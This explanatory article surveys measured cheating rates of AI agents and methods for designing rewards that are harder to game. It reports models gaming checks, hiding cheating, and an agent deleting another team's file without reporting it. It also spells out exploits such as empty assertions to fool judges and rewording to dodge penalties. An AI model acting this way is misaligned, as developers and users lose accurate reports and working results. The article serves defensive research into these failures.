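Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a TechRadar story of 6 December, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on 1 December. Its measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and it covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists more of the results:

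| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. Four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The rate fell from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which supports the claim that newer versions cheat less. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, were also far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

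Small differences near the top mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The definition of cheating also covers more than fitting a score. In one example, an agent told to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

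The percentages depend on the test as much as on the model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on security tasks and that most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). GPT-5.4 took the shortcut in 62.2% of its *BAITBENCH* runs without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks for agents with tools, yet Sonnet 4.6 averaged 69.4% on *BAITBENCH*. A rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't imply a similar rate elsewhere.

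The figures also don't show why the models improved. Developers may have closed loopholes in training or taught their models to respect a task's intent, or the models may have become better at recognising tests for cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them, but models could still recognise the general type. Gabor and colleagues found in *EvilGenie* that cheating declined similarly across successive Anthropic reasoning models, but they could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks, which a fixed set of problems would not include.

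## Designing rewards that are harder to game

A developer can find many of a reward's loopholes before training on it by fuzzing the reward, which means scoring outputs already known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. The method comes from software testing, where developers feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see which ones it mishandles.

### Looking for false accepts before training

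*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, from June 2026, applies fuzzing to checkers for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). The procedure has four steps:

1. Write some tasks with their correct answers.
2. Have a program generate outputs with typical faults, such as two contradictory answers or a right tool name with wrong values, and label each output right or wrong.
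3. Score every output with the checker and with a stricter version of it.
4. Read the outputs that only the looser checker accepts, add a check that rejects them, and repeat with new variations.

The experimenter planted bugs in three checkers, then added checks one at a time. The table shows how many wrong outputs still passed after each new check.

| Task | Check added | Wrong outputs accepted |
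|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None (first number in the output must match) | 100 of 120 |
| | Clearly marked final answer | 28 |
| | No contradictory answers | 28 |
| | Tight numerical tolerance | 0 |
| Tool calls | None (required fields must be present) | 437 of 500 |
| | Right tool name | 374 |
| | Right values | 187 |
| | No extra fields | 124 |
| | No duplicate fields | 62 |
| | No text around the command | 0 |
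| Code | None (visible tests or matching printed text) | 55 of 100 |
| | Right returned value | 26 |
| | Hidden tests | 0 |

The effect of a check depends on which checks come before it. The ban on contradictory answers removed none here, perhaps because the marked-answer rule had already removed them.

A good fuzzing set also needs correct outputs. All 600 tool calls and programs in the table were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored zero, the best possible score. Something similar happened when the experimenter tried an existing tool, jsonschema, on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none of them, but only because it could not parse any.

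An existing maths checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct outputs. However, it could parse fewer formats (76% of outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify), so it might reject correct answers on other data.

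The experimenter also ran a simple learning program that chose among fixed output templates. With the buggy arithmetic checker as its reward, the program reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 17% of its outputs were correct. With the strict checker, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its outputs were correct. This shows that the planted bugs were exploitable, but the test did not use a language model, so it can't be used to estimate how soon one would find them.

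Fuzzing takes little compute, since all of this ran on an ordinary computer. It improves the checker but may not improve the model. Hidden database copies removed many false accepts from the SQL reward, but training with the revised reward did not produce a better model.

### Adding terms to the reward

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't measure anything else the developer wants. The usual fix is to add terms to the reward. F1+ adds penalties for not searching and not answering, and Paulus and colleagues mixed ROUGE with word prediction.

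Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added two penalties to a reward for multiple-choice medical questions. They had told the models to reason between one pair of tags and put the chosen letter between another. Some outputs announced the answer inside the reasoning tags without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning in front of the tags. The new reward was

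$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{preamble}}.$$

*R*_answer is 1 if the answer and format are both right, 0 if only the format is right, and −1 if both are wrong. To compute *P*_leak, a program measures how similar in meaning the reasoning is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity passes a threshold, that similarity is the penalty. *P*_preamble is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning tags.

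Researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions, then tested them on 200 questions from the same exams and 200 from a broader set of health questions. A violation is an output that breaks either rule.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam violations | Health accuracy | Health violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
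| Qwen without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Violations fell in three of the four comparisons. On the unfamiliar health questions, the penalised Llama model did worse on both measures. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the wider knowledge these questions require, but that applies equally to the model without penalties. With 200 questions, the five-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

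The violation rate has a more basic problem, because it tests the model on the same rules that the penalties use in training. A model could lower the rate by rewording the announcement, padding the reasoning until it no longer resembles the listed phrases, or moving the extra text behind the tags, where it isn't counted. Human raters preferred the penalised Llama model's answers more than five times as often as the original Llama model's, but comparing it with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

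The weights are also worth checking by hand. Similarity is at most 1, so a correct answer that leaks still earns at least 0.5 if it has no long preamble, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer earns 0. The leak penalty therefore mostly affects how correct outputs rank against each other. Raising its weight well above 1 would create a worse incentive, because a model could then earn more from a wrong answer than from a right one given too early.

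### Changing the criteria at every step

A rubric is a composite reward with many terms, often dozens. Some of the terms are generic, such as "well-organized", and a policy that learns one layout to satisfy them can use it on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, makes such habits less dependable by changing which criteria count. At each training step:

1. For each prompt, drop a random fraction *f* of the criteria, but keep at least three.
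2. Score all the outputs for that prompt on the criteria that remain.
3. Update the policy with GRPO as usual.
4. Make a new random selection at the next step.

If *s*ₖ is 1 when the judge accepts criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, *w*ₖ is its weight, and *m*ₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All outputs for a prompt must use the same selection of criteria, since GRPO compares them with one another. Testing always uses the full rubric. The judge already grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

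Randomly dropping criteria shrinks every output's average lead or deficit by the same factor, but it adds more noise to a lead that rests on one heavy criterion than to an equal lead spread over several. Suppose two outputs are each 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The first is always either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

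Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions, and the stronger judge's grade was the reference score. The medical test used 1,000 questions with rubrics written by physicians.

The untreated medical run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, is the earlier example of over-optimisation. Its reference score fell from the 31.2% peak to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. The treated runs reached about the same peak but lost less afterwards:

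| Subject and dropout | Best reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Criteria credited only by the training judge | Reward on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medical, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
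| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

(All figures are percentages.) A developer who looked only at the last column would have seen almost no difference between the runs. The gains came mostly from criteria that require content. In science, for example, the stronger judge accepted 41.9% of comparison criteria at step 600 without dropout and 55.9% with 50% dropout. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

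Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science run without dropout had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, and the run with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4.

The smaller gains are uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated one setting, 50% dropout on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model. The first run averaged 26.2%, three points above the untreated run's 23.2%, but the second averaged 23.1%, about the same as the untreated run. The two-point medical gain in the table could also be chance. The seven-point science gain is harder to attribute to chance, although it too rests on one treated run and one untreated run.

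The same caution applies to the choice of *f*. On medical questions, values of *f* from 20% to 50% raised the score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, while 60% lowered it by 0.5. A rival method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the outputs, scored 1.2 points below the untreated run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy can stay in the reward when another is dropped. If three criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together. The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting that was run twice, and it compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout was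 1.1 points worse.

### True answers on a few prompts

Dropout changes how the judge's verdicts are combined, but the policy can still fool the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, released in January 2026, Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge some of the correct answers. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved school maths problems and acted as its own judge. After each solution, the program prompted it with "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

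At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions repeated the final answer or asserted that it was "the only logical conclusion".

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four different models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found empty phrases that most judges accepted. They then put the true answer into the judge's prompt for a random share of problems. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers on 10% of prompts and fell only slightly with 1%.

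The logarithm may be part of the reason one prompt in a hundred is enough. Suppose an empty assertion raises the judge's "Yes" from 95% to 99% on an ordinary prompt, which adds 0.04 to the reward. On a prompt with the true answer, a wrong solution might get a "Yes" probability of 0.1%, which subtracts 6.9. Averaged over a hundred prompts, that penalty is 0.07, which still exceeds the gain. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would remove much of this difference in size, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out. They did not test this explanation, and a yes-or-no reward might need more true answers.

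The method requires about one reliable answer per hundred prompts, which takes little work for arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works for essays or medical advice, where there is no single true answer to give the judge.

### Limiting how far training goes

Two other safeguards leave the reward alone and restrict how much the policy can exploit it. The first is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

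$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the policy's divergence from it, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this gives each output a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in 1,000 outputs, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while an ordinary output earns 0.5. The best policy then uses the exploit 1.2% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.2, 13% when β is 0.1, and 96% when β is 0.05.

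This formula depends only on the reward and the starting probability, so the penalty holds back a rare correct method exactly as much as a rare exploit. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a tight limit prevented most of the improvement. The penalty also gives little protection against an exploit that the starting model already uses often. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

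Early stopping means saving the policy at intervals and ending training when a score stops improving. That score must be separate from the reward, because the reward usually keeps rising after quality falls. The science runs in *Rubric Dropout* suggest that early stopping can help substantially. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run, although taking the best of 30 noisy measurements somewhat exaggerates the policy's real quality. A developer who can afford the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per word, might gain more from stopping on its score than from dropout. Dropout is more useful when developers can't measure the peak reliably.

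Stopping early doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, as Rentschler and Roberts note about the collapse in their own work. Training has to end while the policy could still learn from a better reward, and the next run will have the same flaw. Early stopping also can't help if an exploit dominates before quality has risen at all. The final test needs a different score from the one used to decide when to stop.

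### Separate scores for agents that rewrite agents

Selection on a score can also happen at two levels, when one agent rewrites the code of another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, published in September, built such a system. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program and checks its progress against a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the agent's solutions then do better on private data. If *x̂*ₜ is the solution that agent *a* returns for task *t*, its grade is

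$$g(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{private}}(\hat x_t).$$

The inner agent has no access to the private scores, so a solution that fits only the public score does not raise the agent's grade.

The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Some of that rise could come from picking the best of many noisy grades. On four outside benchmarks, though, the final agent matched or beat an agent that the same company's engineers had developed over two years.

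Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a kind of task not used in the selection. Each agent made small programs for graphics processors run faster when tested in isolation. The researchers put these programs into real training code and checked how much of the speedup remained. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the first agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run, 32% for the last and 39% for the human-designed agent.

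With 38 cases, the fall from 55% to 32% means a drop from 21 cases to 12, and the last agent leads the human-designed one by only three cases. The researchers say they can't tell from the rates which rewrites caused the change. The rates also don't show that separating the scores caused it, since no comparison run selected agents on the public score.

The rewritten code itself gives few clues. It includes a reminder that a private score will decide the result, which may have helped, and a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores. When the researchers replayed that rule, they found it had never changed a choice. Another rewrite repaired a private scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. The repair was useful, but it suggests that the agent's code could affect the private scorer, and an agent with that access could also have raised its own score. The private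 scorer therefore needs separate permissions that prevent the agent from changing it.

### More criteria or simpler metrics

Composite rewards and rubrics address loopholes by adding to the reward. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) instead recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. He suspects that each time developers retrain a whole language model to score well on a new task, a kind of overfitting distorts its behavior elsewhere, though he says nobody can be sure because the models are so opaque.

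A simple metric can still be easy to game. Token F1 fits on one line but rewards hedging, and a thumbs-up is even simpler and can also be gamed. The advantage of a short formula is that a developer can find its faults on paper. Nobody can do that for a judge with 30 criteria, and in the untreated medical run the training judge credited about 40% of the criteria against the stronger judge's verdict. But a short formula for medical advice would leave out much of what patients need, and training on it would not reward the policy for supplying the rest.

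The case for narrow models is also mixed. The models that listed trains or copied hints exploited their checkers even though they were trained on a single kind of task. A narrow domain might make a good checker easier to write, and it would limit where a bad habit can do damage. Acemoglu's suspicion about wider distortion is separate from the claim about inflated scores. A developer could test it by training a model on one narrow metric and measuring it on unrelated tasks before and after.

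Another economist, Gans (2026), argues in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that confining AI to safe domains would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations. He would rather deal with faults as they appear, which depends on noticing them. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but an inflated benchmark score can go unnoticed for as long as everybody uses the same formula.

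The experiments support a compromise in which the reward is short enough to test thoroughly and the remaining criteria go into the evaluation, where the policy can't train on them. If the task is too open-ended for a short reward, a rubric with some true answers and a separate stopping score is a reasonable second choice.

### A plan for one search agent

Suppose a developer wants to train a search agent to answer short factual questions from a collection of documents. The developer wants to be able to claim that the agent finds correct answers in the documents. Every training question has a reference answer, so the reward doesn't need a model judge or a rubric.

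**The reward.** The agent gives one final answer or says that it doesn't know. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, a wrong answer −0.5, and a missing answer −0.6. The checker accepts a list of equivalent forms for each reference, such as different ways of writing a date, and rejects any answer that names two candidates. For the reference "14 March 1879", this gives:

| Final answer | Token F1 | Planned reward |
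|---|---|---|
| "14 March 1879" | 1.00 | 1 |
| "March 14, 1879" | 1.00 | 1 |
| "14 March 1880" | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| "14 March 1879 or 14 March 1880" | 0.60 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −0.6 |

An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. A developer whose users mind errors more can raise the penalties for wrong and missing answers together. The reward includes no bonus for searching because a policy could earn one with pointless searches.

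The main danger is that a weak agent learns to say "I don't know" to everything before it learns to search, so wrong answers carry no penalty for the first 200 steps. The developer also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that training follows the average reward.

Before training, a program writes 1,600 final answers to 200 questions. A quarter are correct answers in unusual forms, and the rest are near misses, double answers, empty fields and right answers outside the answer field. The developer fixes the checker until it accepts at most 1% of the wrong answers and rejects at most 2% of the right ones, then repeats the test on new questions.

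The developer trains three seeds with this reward and three with token F1, using the same mild penalty for drift in all six runs. Every 50 steps, a model judge uses the reference answers to grade the agent on 500 development questions. The developer stops a run when that grade has not improved for three measurements in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

For the final test, the developer sets aside 1,000 new questions and uses a program to make a second copy of the documents with each answer changed, for example from 1879 to 1881. A person then checks 100 of the edits, because another document may still contain the original answer. In the prompt, the developer instructs the agent to rely on the documents. Each agent answers every question twice, once with each copy, and passes only if both answers are right. An agent that answers from memory will usually fail with the altered copy.

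Suppose the share of questions the agent answers correctly with the original documents rises from 40% to 58%. If the share that pass with both the original and the altered copy rises from 32% to 49%, nearly all of the gain remains under the stricter test. If that share rises only to 36%, most of the gain came from questions the agent gets right only when the documents are unchanged. The developer then reads 100 of those cases to see whether the agent ignored the altered passage, failed to find it, or was given a faulty edit.

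With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a change is about 2.2 points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the developer treats a gain below five points as unproven. The same limit applies to the difference between the two rewards, and the new reward must also do better with all three seeds. If the developer changes the reward because of the result, the next version must be tested on new questions and new edits to the documents.
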